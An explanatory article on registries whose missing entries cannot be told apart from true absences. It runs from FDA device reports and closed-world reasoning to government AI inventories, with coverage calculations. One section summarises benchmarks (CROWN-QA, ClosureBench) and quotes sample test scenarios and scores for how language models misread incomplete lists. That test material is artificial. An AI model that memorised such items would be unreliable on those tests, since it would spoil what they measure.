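# Silently incomplete registries in AI oversight

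## What registries do in AI oversight, and what a silent gap is

A registry is a list that people consult as the authority on which things of some kind exist or have happened. Governments keep registries of companies, chemicals, nuclear materials and medical devices. More recently, they and others have begun to keep registries of AI models and systems, AI incidents, the origins of images and text, and the computing power that developers use. Much of AI oversight consists of looking something up in one of these registries. When a search returns nothing, the thing may not exist, or nobody may have entered it. A silent gap is a missing entry that the person searching cannot tell apart from a true absence. A declared gap is a missing entry or blank field that is marked in the registry as missing, delayed or out of scope.

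The difference is easiest to see in an older registry that has nothing to do with AI.

### The stapler reports

For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. It publishes some of them in a searchable database, MAUDE, which doctors and hospital engineers use to check whether a device has a history of problems. Some years ago a surgeon, Douglas Kwazneski, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler, a tool that cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He later searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

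Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) published the explanation in March 2019, in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. The FDA had let makers of certain devices apply for an exemption from filing individual public reports. They instead sent the agency periodic spreadsheets, which went into an internal repository. At least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016. In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the repository received nearly 10,000. A doctor searching MAUDE would have seen fewer than one in a hundred of the stapler reports the FDA received that year.

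The exemption was meant to save labour. Larry Kessler, the former official who proposed it, recalled that about 15 reviewers received thousands of reports each month, and that many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". The FDA at first published the list of exempt devices but later stopped, and the programme became so obscure that Robert Califf, the agency's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told the reporters he had never heard of it.

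The one-in-a-hundred figure covers only staplers in 2016. At the end of May 2019, KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* gave the FDA's own totals for staplers and staples together from 2011 to 2018. Of nearly 110,000 reports, more than 56,000 had been out of public view. Experts told the reporters that "staple" and "stapler" were just two names for the same problem, but a search under one name would miss whatever manufacturers had filed under the other. Coverage is the share of the things relevant to a question that a registry contains, so it makes no sense to quote a coverage figure without stating the question. Coverage was below 1% for staplers in 2016 and a little below 50% for staplers and staples over the eight years.

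The agency then acted fairly quickly on the programme, formally ending the exemptions in June 2019. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren reported 108 exemptions since 1997, announced letters revoking those of the last 13 manufacturers, and released the data from 1999 onwards. KFF Health News reported that the release contained 5.7 million reports, while MedTech Dive put the total filed under the programme at more than six million. The agency acted slowly on the staplers. Internal staplers stayed in the lowest-risk class, alongside tongue depressors and bandages, until FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) moved them up a class and required review before sale. That order also notes that the agency may base a reclassification only on publicly available evidence. If so, the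 hidden reports were of limited use for this purpose even to the officials who could read them.

The omissions continued after 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found the FDA had continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a single platform for all its products would replace MAUDE that May. Its faster publication and easier searching will help with the reports that reach it as individual entries.

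### Three conditions

The stapler searches could mislead people only if entries were missing, the people searching could not tell, and they acted on the result.

The figures above establish that entries were missing, and the evidence that outside users didn't know about the gap is nearly as strong. Matthew Baretich, a biomedical engineer who helps Denver-area hospitals analyse injuries and choose equipment, scanned MAUDE regularly but did not know the term "alternative summary report". Neither did any of the device specialists at the ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an annual list of technology hazards. The FDA's own reviewers had both files. Whether a gap is silent therefore depends on the reader, and the people who run a registry may see a gap that its users can't.

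A silent gap can also become a declared gap without anyone filling it. From 2017 the FDA required exempt manufacturers to put a "companion" report into MAUDE giving the total number of events in each quarter. The details were still not public, but a careful reader could now learn that they existed and how many events they covered.

Evidence that people acted on the empty searches is thinner. KFF Health News quotes Baretich on equipment purchases, a consultant who said that sales representatives could print out only the public reports when pitching to doctors, and a former FDA official, S. Lori Brown, who warned that doctors relying on those reports could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a device. These accounts are plausible, but none ties a particular injury to an empty search. The third condition failed in Kwazneski's case, because he asked other surgeons instead of reading "no reports"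 as "no malfunctions". That reading would have applied the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever is not recorded is false.

### Permit lists, warning lists and counts

What a missing entry does depends on what people use the registry for.

A permit list allows only the things on it. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed one for AI. Developers of models above a size and capability threshold would file descriptions of them confidentially with the government, and deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful. If an official loses a filing, an honest developer cannot sell a legitimate product, so it notices at once and has every reason to complain until the filing is found. Engineers say that such a list fails closed, meaning that permission is refused when the supporting record is missing. Designers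 of computer access controls have favoured this arrangement since the 1970s, largely because its mistakes are discovered in ordinary use.

Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out that the argument assumes denied access is a safe state. A hospital computer that fails closed may lock an emergency doctor out of a patient's file, and the patient could die as a result. A permit list also requires the people checking it to know which things should be on it. Under the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, smaller models need no registration, so a customer offered an unregistered model has to work out whether it falls below the threshold or its developer has broken the law. The proposal lets customers ask the developer for evidence of registration. This rightly puts the burden on the developer, provided the customer knows the model is large enough to need registration.

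A warning list works the other way round, because it lists the things to stop. A bank checks a new customer against a list of people under sanctions, and a surgeon checks a stapler against MAUDE. A missing entry lets something through, so the list fails open. The party that gets through has no reason to complain, and the person checking sees the same blank result as for an innocent customer or a sound device. Clearance means treating something as acceptable because a search found nothing against it, and an incomplete warning list leads to mistaken clearance. Months or years may pass before anyone has reason to look again, and then only because the harm was discovered another way, as it was with the locked stapler.

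Other people add up the entries to measure how large a risk is or whether it is growing. A missing entry makes the total too small, but the total does not look wrong. MAUDE received 18 stapler reports in 2011 and 79 in 2018, which made it look as if staplers seldom misfired. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, manufacturers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet that only the FDA could see. One such spreadsheet listed 1,175 patients, who would appear as a single entry in a count of public reports.

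Gaps distort trends as well as totals, and they can make a problem appear to be getting worse. Medtronic, the leading maker of surgical staplers, publicly reported about 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended. Someone with only the public data would see an elevenfold increase in problems, but much of it may come from the change in how reports were filed. Even a complete count has to be compared with how often people use the product. Several commenters on the stapler reclassification made this point, citing the very large number of operations involved, and the FDA agreed.

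### The four kinds of AI registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the fullest published design for a national register of advanced models, cites MAUDE among its precedents from other industries. Four kinds of AI registry matter here.

**Registries of models and systems** take their entries from developers or from the public bodies that use the systems. New York City has listed its agencies' algorithmic tools since a 2019 order, and China requires providers of certain algorithms to register them. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which McKernon and colleagues describe as primarily a contact directory for regulators. The registry they propose would work as a permit list, because business customers would have to check that a model is registered before using it.

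**Incident registries** collect cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Companies report some of these cases to regulators. Volunteers and editors compile others, largely from news coverage, in public registries such as the AI Incident Database. Researchers and officials use the registries to count incidents, and buyers use them to check a product for past problems before signing a contract.

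Content provenance systems let cameras, editing programs and AI image generators attach a signed record of origin to a file, which newsrooms, online platforms and viewers can check. A newsroom that accepts only photographs with a valid camera record is using the records as a permit list. If a platform instead labels pictures whose record names an AI generator, it is using them as a warning list, and a picture with no record passes as an ordinary photograph.

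**Computing power.** Developers report how many calculations they used to train a model. Governments use this count as a rough proxy for what the model can do, and further duties apply above a set threshold. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a developer doesn't report a training run, the model's count can stay below the threshold when it should be above it.

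Most of these uses are warning lists and counts, where nobody complains about a missing entry. People would be most likely to notice gaps in the permit list for models, but that is the one use that is still mainly a proposal.

### Incomplete, false and altered records

Incompleteness is easy to confuse with other registry faults, which need different remedies. In its 2019 statement, the FDA listed "incomplete" and "inaccurate" data as separate limitations of device reports, along with late, duplicate, unverified and biased data.

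A false entry is in the registry but wrong. The *BMJ* study that Kenner describes found that 11% of the summary reports listed a single adverse event when they covered more, which hid nearly 12,000 events. An inspector can catch this kind of error by comparing the entry with the material behind it. The same study found that 38% of reports had "insufficient information" entered in the field for the device's problem. This gap is declared, so any reader of the report can see it.

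A late report leaves a silent gap until it arrives, because a search in the meantime returns the same results as if the event had never happened. Another *BMJ* study covered about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, manufacturers had filed 71% of them on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after the event, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. In BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the researchers call the database incomplete for this reason, though they could not identify what harm the delays had done.

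Tampering means changing or deleting an entry after it was filed. Digital signatures and logs that allow additions but no deletions are good defences against it, but they protect only the entries already in the registry. All 84 stapler reports from 2016 could have been accurate, signed and unaltered, and the surgeon searching them would have been no better off.

The designs for AI registries have the same division. McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which should keep the entries accurate but does nothing about developers who never filed. They rely on two other measures to address non-filing: fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, and customers who refuse to use a model they cannot find in the register.

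## What follows when something is not on the list

A customer may reject a model because it is not in the register, and a surgeon may trust a stapler because MAUDE has no reports of it. Both draw a conclusion from the absence of a record. Database researchers worked out in the 1970s what must be true for such a conclusion to hold.

### Two readings of a blank

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) uses an airline's database as an example. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a traveller making the closed-world assumption concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing from the database is unknown, so the traveller can't tell whether the flight connects them.

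The open-world assumption makes simple questions unanswerable, even though it seems the more careful choice. Reiter imagines a school with four teachers and three students, and a database with four entries recording who teaches whom. Two of the teachers teach student B. A person asked who does *not* teach B would name the other two. Under the open-world assumption, the database yields no names, because it has no entry stating that a teacher does not teach B. The school could record the eight pairings that don't occur. In a real database, though, negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so designers leave the negative ones out and let users infer them.

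Reading a missing entry as a no saves a great deal of work, on a condition that Reiter states: "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school isn't sure whether a certain teacher teaches student C, it can't leave the pairing blank, because users will read the blank as a no. Reiter thought the condition held in most applications. That is reasonable for an airline that writes its own timetable, but much less so for an editor who collects AI incidents from news coverage.

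The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose an investigation establishes that one of two chatbots gave a patient dangerous advice, but not which one. Nothing on record identifies either chatbot as the one responsible, so the closed-world assumption implies that neither was, which contradicts the investigation. Reiter proved that databases without such either-or entries avoid this problem.

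*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a procedure in which a computer concludes that a statement is false once every possible proof of it has failed. Clark showed that any "no" reached this way also follows from a "completed" database, roughly the original plus an unwritten claim that its definitions leave nothing out. The procedure can't check that claim, so however thorough the search, someone still needs an independent reason to believe the database is complete.

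### Complete for one question

Both assumptions are extreme. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that the open-world assumption never permits the answer "no", while the closed-world assumption gives that answer even when nobody has grounds for it. Motro (1986), in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, had traced the problem to making the closed-world assumption about a whole database at once, and proposed marking the parts for which it is correct, so that each answer could come with a statement of whether it was complete.

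An incomplete database can still give a complete answer. Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, tests for this by asking whether adding the entries that may be missing could change the answer. For example, if a model registry has gaps only among small models, late filings cannot change the answer to a question about large ones, so a user who finds no matching entry for a large model can take the answer to be no.

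Somebody has to know where a registry's gaps are, and the entries rarely show them. *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* (Nutt and Razniewski, 2012) describes a real school district whose schools could choose how much data to put into the central database. When a search didn't return a student, the district couldn't tell whether the student lacked the property in question or the school had never sent the data. Blank fields were also ambiguous. In the paper's worked example, a class with no form teacher on record might not have been given one yet, or the secretary might have forgotten to enter the name. The paper proposes formal statements about what is complete, for instance that the database contains the name and class of every student in an arts class, though perhaps not the home town. A registry's operator can publish a similar coverage statement, listing what the registry covers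 completely, for which period, and what it leaves out.

Razniewski and colleagues give examples of where the closed-world assumption is reasonable, including a company's list of employees and a university's list of students. The student list is reliable because nobody becomes a student without the sign-up that creates the entry. A permit list for AI models would be reliable in the same way about which models have permission. If registration is what gives permission, an unregistered model has none, even if its developer neglected to file. As a list of which large models exist, however, the same registry would depend on developers having filed.

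Measuring coverage also requires a well-defined full set. Razniewski and colleagues contrast the member states of the United Nations, which anyone can count, with Albert Einstein's hobbies, which might or might not include eating chocolate. AI incidents are closer to the hobbies until someone defines what counts as an incident.

People often assume that if a record has some entries of a certain kind for a subject, it has them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this assumption often holds in general-purpose knowledge bases. It works very well for birthplaces, since a person has only one, but badly for spouses, since a person may have had several. A device can likewise have many malfunctions, so a few reports don't show that the record is complete. Nobody could tell from the 84 stapler reports that reached MAUDE in 2016 that there were thousands more elsewhere, and those 84 may well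 have reassured people that the reporting system was working.

### What a blank search does to the odds

Most users can't establish that a registry is complete, but if they have some idea of its coverage, they can work out how strong the evidence of absence is when a search finds nothing.

Take 1,000 products, of which 100 have a certain problem. A registry with 60% coverage lists 60 of those 100. If it lists no sound product by mistake, 940 products are unlisted and 40 of them have the problem, so the chance that an unlisted product has it is 40 in 940, or 4.3%. In general, if a share p of subjects has the problem and the registry lists a share c of those, the chance for an unlisted subject is

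p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

| Share with the problem (p) | Coverage 95% | Coverage 60% | Coverage 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.40% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 29% | 49% |

If a user believes that coverage is 95% when it is really 60%, and p is 10%, the user puts the risk at 0.55% instead of 4.3%, an understatement of nearly eightfold. A blank search multiplies the odds, the ratio of subjects with the problem to subjects without it, by 1 − c. The user multiplies by 0.05 instead of 0.40, so the odds are too low by a factor of eight whatever p is. Overestimating coverage by a given amount distorts the odds most when coverage is high. A user who is also 35 points too high, but believes 40% when the truth is 5%, understates the odds by a factor of only about 1.6.

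The error can easily change a decision. Suppose missing a faulty product costs 50 times as much as one further inspection, which would reliably find the fault. Inspecting is then worth the money whenever the risk of a fault is above 2%. A user who believes coverage is 95% when it is actually 60% skips an inspection that is worth paying for.

Search teams use the same formula when they look for wrecks at sea, where c is the chance of spotting the wreck if it lies in the square they have just searched. In the 1968 hunt for the American submarine *Scorpion*, the analysts could estimate c from the depth of the water. Few users of a registry have such good evidence for estimating it.

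A few mistaken listings barely change what a missing entry implies. If the registry also lists 5% of the sound products by mistake, the 4.3% becomes 4.5%. Selective omission is a more serious complication. The formula uses the same c for every subject with the problem, so it fails when those with something to hide are the most likely to be missing.

The other complication is that c is a share of subjects, while published figures are often shares of reports. Fewer than 1% of the stapler reports from 2016 were in MAUDE, but a surgeon looks up a stapler, and a bad one generates many reports. If each report had an independent 1% chance of being public, a stapler with 100 reports would have a 63% chance of showing at least one, and the database would be much more useful than the 1% suggests. But the FDA granted exemptions to particular manufacturers for particular devices, so a great many reports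 about one stapler could be missing from MAUDE together.

### From "not listed" to "safe"

A buyer who clears a product after a blank search relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The search would have found an entry if there was one.
2. The registry is meant to cover this kind of product and this kind of problem.
3. Everything it is meant to cover is in it.
4. A product without that kind of problem is safe.

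Searches can miss entries for simple reasons, as with the reports split between "staple" and "stapler". This is the easiest of the four explanations to test. The buyer can try other names, and can search for an entry they know is in the registry to see whether it comes up.

Scope is easy to overlook because a registry can be complete and still not cover the model being searched for. If small models are exempt from registration, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, a small model's absence gives no information about it. In the formula, c is zero for anything out of scope, so the risk is the same after the search as before.

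Completeness is the premise people usually argue about, and taken literally it is nearly always false. But the buyer only needs coverage (c) to be high, provided that the share of faulty products (p) is not also high. If coverage is 95% and one in a hundred products in the group is faulty, a blank search is strong reassurance. If half the group is faulty, a product with a blank search still has an almost 5% chance of being faulty.

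The step from "no such problem" to "safe" is the weakest, and improving the registry does little to strengthen it. An incident registry holds only incidents that have already happened and that somebody noticed and reported, so a model released last week will be missing from it whatever its faults. With sanctions lists, if being on the official list is what puts a person under sanctions, then someone who is truly absent from it is not under sanctions, and the first three premises cause little trouble. But a bank that also concludes the customer is honest is assuming something the list was never meant to support.

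A blank search is evidence of absence whenever coverage, c, is above zero, because it multiplies the odds that there was something to find by 1 − c. The odds barely change at 5% coverage but fall to a twentieth of their previous value at 95%, which is better evidence than many medical tests provide. People make the same inference when they conclude from an airline timetable that a flight doesn't run. Some reject the whole argument with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The slogan is wrong about evidence, though it is right as a warning against certainty, since some risk remains at any coverage below 100%.

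### AI models as checkers

AI systems now do some registry lookups themselves, and a checker that treats every missing entry as a "no" would quickly turn unmarked gaps into clearances. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark that tests how language models interpret missing entries.

Its core is 2,500 pairs of invented examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, none of which supports a "yes". They differ only in how much the list covers. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and none of the three listed titles contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" when the titles come from the conference's "master index" and "unknown" when they come from a "highlights digest". Half of the pairs use a partial list like the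 digest. The rest use a list that is complete but covers the wrong set, such as main-track papers when the question is about all tracks. A model that always gives the same answer gets half of the examples right but never both in a pair.

With a plain prompt, the models gave an unjustified "no" in 37% (Qwen3.5-9B), 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76% (Gemma-4-12B) of the cases where the answer was unknown. These rates may well be higher in everyday use, because even the plain prompt included the question of whether the "observed absence licenses a negative answer", a stronger hint than most people would give.

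Min and colleagues then changed the instructions to try to improve the results. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of "unknown" cases in which the model's answer was "no", and the second is the percentage of "no" cases in which its answer was "unknown".

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
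| Rule about completeness stated | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its unjustified "no" answers but more than doubled its unjustified "unknown" answers. A second look made Qwen even more cautious but made Gemma less cautious. These instructions mostly changed how readily a model said "no" and did much less to improve its ability to tell a complete list from a partial one. Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors, which slightly understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. With the rule and reasoning together, Haiku got both halves right in 80% of pairs, up from 48% with the plain prompt.

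The improvement came mainly where the text stated the coverage outright. Where the text only implied it, as with "master index" and "highlights digest", the models were right about the partial list at most 28% of the time under the four main prompts, and Gemma was never right under three of them. Another prompt, the second look, raised Qwen's accuracy on these partial lists to 58%, but Qwen was then right about only 54% of the matching complete lists, so it did little better than chance.

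Another prompt asked each model to write down what the question covered, what the list covered, and whether the list covered the whole question. When the final answer was wrong, the first error was most often in the description of the list, in 45% to 72% of cases depending on the model. The models were worse at recognising a partial list than at reasoning from one. A sceptic could object that the labels follow from how Min and colleagues built the examples, and that a sensible person might not take their phrase "update bulletin" as a sure sign of a partial list.

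In tests on real conference proceedings, the models were given an incomplete selection of titles and the plain prompt. Haiku correctly answered "unknown" 20% of the time and Gemma 1%. Qwen did so 74% of the time, but it also answered "unknown" for most of the complete lists, and when given the rule, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings.

The drug label results are more worrying, because a notice that a source is incomplete gives no protection if the checker overlooks it. American labels open with a page of highlights, which carries a notice that it does not contain all the information needed to use the drug. Min and colleagues showed the models this page and asked whether a phrase appeared in the full section on warnings. Haiku gave an unjustified "no" about 80% of the time, with or without the rule, and 15% of the time when told to reason first.

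All three models are small. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested some larger models on the narrower skill of following a stated rule about missing information. It pairs each of 320 scenarios with three rules, giving 960 examples. The first rule treats missing facts as unknown, the second treats them as false, and the third treats them as false only in categories that the prompt declares complete. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. The statement that the service may go live is therefore unknown under the first rule and false under the second.

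A program that always read blanks the same way could score 70% overall, so Belardinelli and colleagues also counted how often each model got all three versions of a scenario right. On the 192 scenarios where the rule can change the answer, Llama 4 Maverick scored 99%, Mistral Medium 3.5 78%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 77% and Llama 4 Scout 18%. Given Maverick's score, the questions were probably clear. Maverick is older than the Mistral and DeepSeek models, so a newer model is not automatically a better checker.

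The typical mistake was the reverse of the one in CROWN-QA. When the prompt said a category was complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "false" only 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 only 57%, although both were right every time a category was open. The mistakes probably differ because Belardinelli and colleagues told the models which categories were complete and treated the rest as open by default, whereas in CROWN-QA the models had to judge completeness from the wording.

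How much each mistake matters depends on what the list is for. On a warning list, an unjustified "no" clears something that may be dangerous, while an unjustified "unknown" makes somebody do an extra check. On a permit list, an unjustified "unknown" leaves pending a request that the checker should have refused. When Belardinelli and colleagues asked models for actions instead of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 requested more information in over 20% of the cases that called for a refusal.

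Neither benchmark includes a large model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Such models may well do better, and Maverick's result suggests that a good model can follow a stated rule. Judging an unlabelled list is harder, and the only scores for it come from the three small models.

Real checkers will often have several registries, some complete and some not. Belardinelli and colleagues simulated this with two sources, one complete for certain categories and the other partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller DeepSeek model, treated a missing entry in the partial source as a "no" 30% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did, but in 14% of cases it failed to answer "no" when a missing entry in the complete source justified it.

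## Why entries are missing from registries of AI systems and models

A blank search is easier to interpret if the person searching knows why an entry might be missing. An AI system can be missing from a registry for seven main reasons:

- The system is outside the legal scope, so the registry's rules never applied to it.
- The rules would apply, but the system has an exemption.
- Only riskier systems need an entry, and the owner classified this one as low risk.
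- The owner withheld the entry as sensitive.
- The entry is late.
- The system has an entry under another name, or shares one with another system.
- The rules required an entry and nobody filed it.

Failing to file is a breach, and filing late may be one. The other reasons for a missing entry can all be lawful. A search finds nothing whatever the reason, so an outsider often can't tell a careful owner from a negligent one.

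### What the Dutch 5% measures

Public bodies in the Netherlands describe the algorithms they use in a public Algorithm Register. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (October 2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 public bodies, chosen for their effect on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they were using and any they had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied. They listed 433 systems, and the auditors found 22 of these, or 5%, in the Algorithm Register.

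The 5% does not measure how well Dutch agencies complied with the rules. Only 120 of the 433 systems were in use. Another 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended, and the status of the other five was unknown. Not every system in use needed an entry, and neither registration deadline had arrived. National policy asked for "impactful" systems to be in the register by the end of 2025, and the AI Act as it then stood required registration of high-risk systems in 2026.

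To calculate a compliance rate, the auditors would have needed to know how many systems had to be in the register and how many of those were in it. The public bodies rated 30 of their current systems as high-risk, but the published totals don't show how many of those were among the 22 systems registered. The register could have contained anywhere from 0% to 73% of them.

The 5% is a more useful measure of coverage. Someone who consulted the register to learn what AI the Dutch government was using or trying out would have missed nearly all of it. Someone interested only in systems in use would have found at most 22 of 120, or 18%. The real figures are probably lower, because the auditors relied on what the bodies told them and did not check whether the lists were complete. They also left out military and national security systems, and any AI that civil servants used on their own initiative.

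### Out of scope, exempt or withheld

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those developed solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that both exclusions remain after the changes of July 2026. A military targeting system will therefore be missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems even if everyone files everything the law requires. This kind of gap is the easiest to declare, because one sentence in a coverage statement is enough and anyone can check it against the law.

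Exemptions are harder to check from outside because they depend on facts about the particular system. US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but they may leave out some research projects and sensitive uses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development, so the public could see at most 61.

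How much an omission matters depends on which of the two grounds applies. The public loses little when a registry omits a research project that never touches a real tax return, but a lot when it omits a tool that helps build cases against taxpayers, because a worried taxpayer or a journalist would search for that tool. Even if every official applies the rules honestly, the more a use affects people under investigation, the more likely it is to be missing.

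GAO's auditors could count the unpublished uses because they had the internal inventory, but readers of the Justice Department's public inventory have less information. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the 2025 inventory had 315 entries, 188 of them for active uses, and that the department acknowledged withholding some information because the law restricts sharing it. Readers therefore know that a use missing from the inventory may still exist, but they can't tell how much was withheld or how much weight to give a missing entry. Publishing even the number of withheld uses would help, as the FDA's "companion" reports did for medical devices.

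### Late entries and entries under other names

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. The public learned of it from 404 Media, a news site. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added it to its AI inventory in late January 2026 and said its agents had started using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS had updated the inventory in July 2025 without including the app. For about eight months, then, the inventory omitted a face-recognition tool that DHS itself classifies as high-impact, the category that requires the most safeguards.

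Some of this delay comes from the publication schedule. Agencies publish their inventories once a year, and the 2025 round was late after a long government shutdown. If an agency starts using a tool just after one inventory comes out, the tool can be missing for a year without anyone breaking a rule. The schedule doesn't explain why the app was missing in July, two months after agents began using it.

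An entry can also be present but out of date. In January 2026, DHS still described a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. In July it changed the entry to show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using the tool since June 2025. Until then, anyone using the inventory to count the tools in use would have missed it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who praised the detail in the new entry but said that ICE, "intentionally or not", had hidden the tool from the public.

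Vague names and descriptions can also make it hard to tell whether a system is missing. NBC News reported that an error in an AI tool for screening résumés had led ICE to send recruits to its offices without training. The January inventory included an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which ICE had begun using that month, but the entry was too vague for FedScoop to establish whether this was the same tool. If it wasn't, ICE may have had a second screening tool that was missing from the inventory.

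Searching by supplier can also mislead. People had long assumed that DHS used products from Palantir, a data-analysis company, but the company's name first appeared in the department's AI inventory in January 2026. A search of earlier inventories for "Palantir" would have returned nothing, whether or not DHS was using the company's AI.

Several uses can also share one entry. GAO found an IRS entry for a model built to select tax returns for audit for a research programme. Two other business units had since started using it to pick returns that looked risky, and all three uses were in the same entry. Another entry combined a program that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. GAO thought these should be separate entries. IRS officials disagreed, because they define a "use case" as a scenario in which several models may work towards one goal.

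The dispute over the two programming tools is mostly about tidy record-keeping, but GAO has the better argument on the audit model. A model that works acceptably for one group of taxpayers may do badly on another, so someone needs to assess the risk each time a new unit adopts it. If the model has a single entry, new uses can go unassessed. They also go uncounted, just as 1,175 pelvic mesh patients could appear as one public report.

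### Required and never filed

GAO's auditors also reviewed documents and interviewed the responsible officials to find AI uses that the IRS had omitted even from its internal inventory. One was the AI that ID.me, a contractor, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly by biometric identification. Others were tools that the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit uses to gather online information and build criminal cases. The unit later said it planned to submit seven more uses.

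Officials gave mostly mundane explanations. Those responsible for the ID.me contract did not know the company was using AI. Others knew that the IRS had an AI inventory but not that it covered contractors' tools, which the 2025 policy did not spell out. Criminal Investigation officials said that the White House budget office's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial products. They added that they might have left some uses out because an entry would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. Any use they deliberately withheld was not filed at all, so even the IRS's own AI governance team could not see that it was missing. GAO suggested giving sensitive tools a brief entry in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate one.

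If those seven uses were the only omissions, the internal inventory had 126 of 133 active uses, or about 95%. The true share could be lower, because the IRS had not reviewed all its existing contracts for AI. Officials had run some searches using terms from the budget office's guidance, but a procurement official told GAO that thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Searching them for the word "AI" could miss many uses, since contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it. The inventory listed software with an AI feature that could search the full text of IRS contracts, but as of May 2025, procurement officials had no plans to use it to look for AI.

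The 95% would also be an average over very different parts of the agency. None of the Criminal Investigation tools that GAO asked about were covered.

The problem also occurs outside the IRS. One Dutch public body told the Algemene Rekenkamer that its software increasingly came with AI components, so there was a real chance it would acquire AI without knowing it. An owner can't register a system it doesn't know it has, so raising the penalty for not filing will do little to get such systems registered.

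Staff shortages make the problem worse. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 after losing staff, and by May it was accepting entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials told GAO that they preferred a partial entry to none. GAO, which found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, suggested making key fields compulsory from the start. The officials' preference was reasonable, because readers can see the empty fields in a partial entry and ask about them, but the inventory gives them no sign of a system that was never filed. If compulsory fields discouraged busy staff from filing at all, the inventory would be less complete even though its entries looked better.

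Late filing also distorts the trend. The IRS inventory listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 active ones in June 2025. Most of the increase is probably real growth, but in the last six months of that period staff added 10 contracted uses that already existed.

Britain's public registry has the same problem on a national scale. It consists of records that follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing how and why a public body uses an algorithmic tool. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government kept a register of AI systems across departments. The responsible minister answered by describing this standard, which covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). Tools that do neither are out of scope, and somebody has to decide whether a tool's influence is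 significant.

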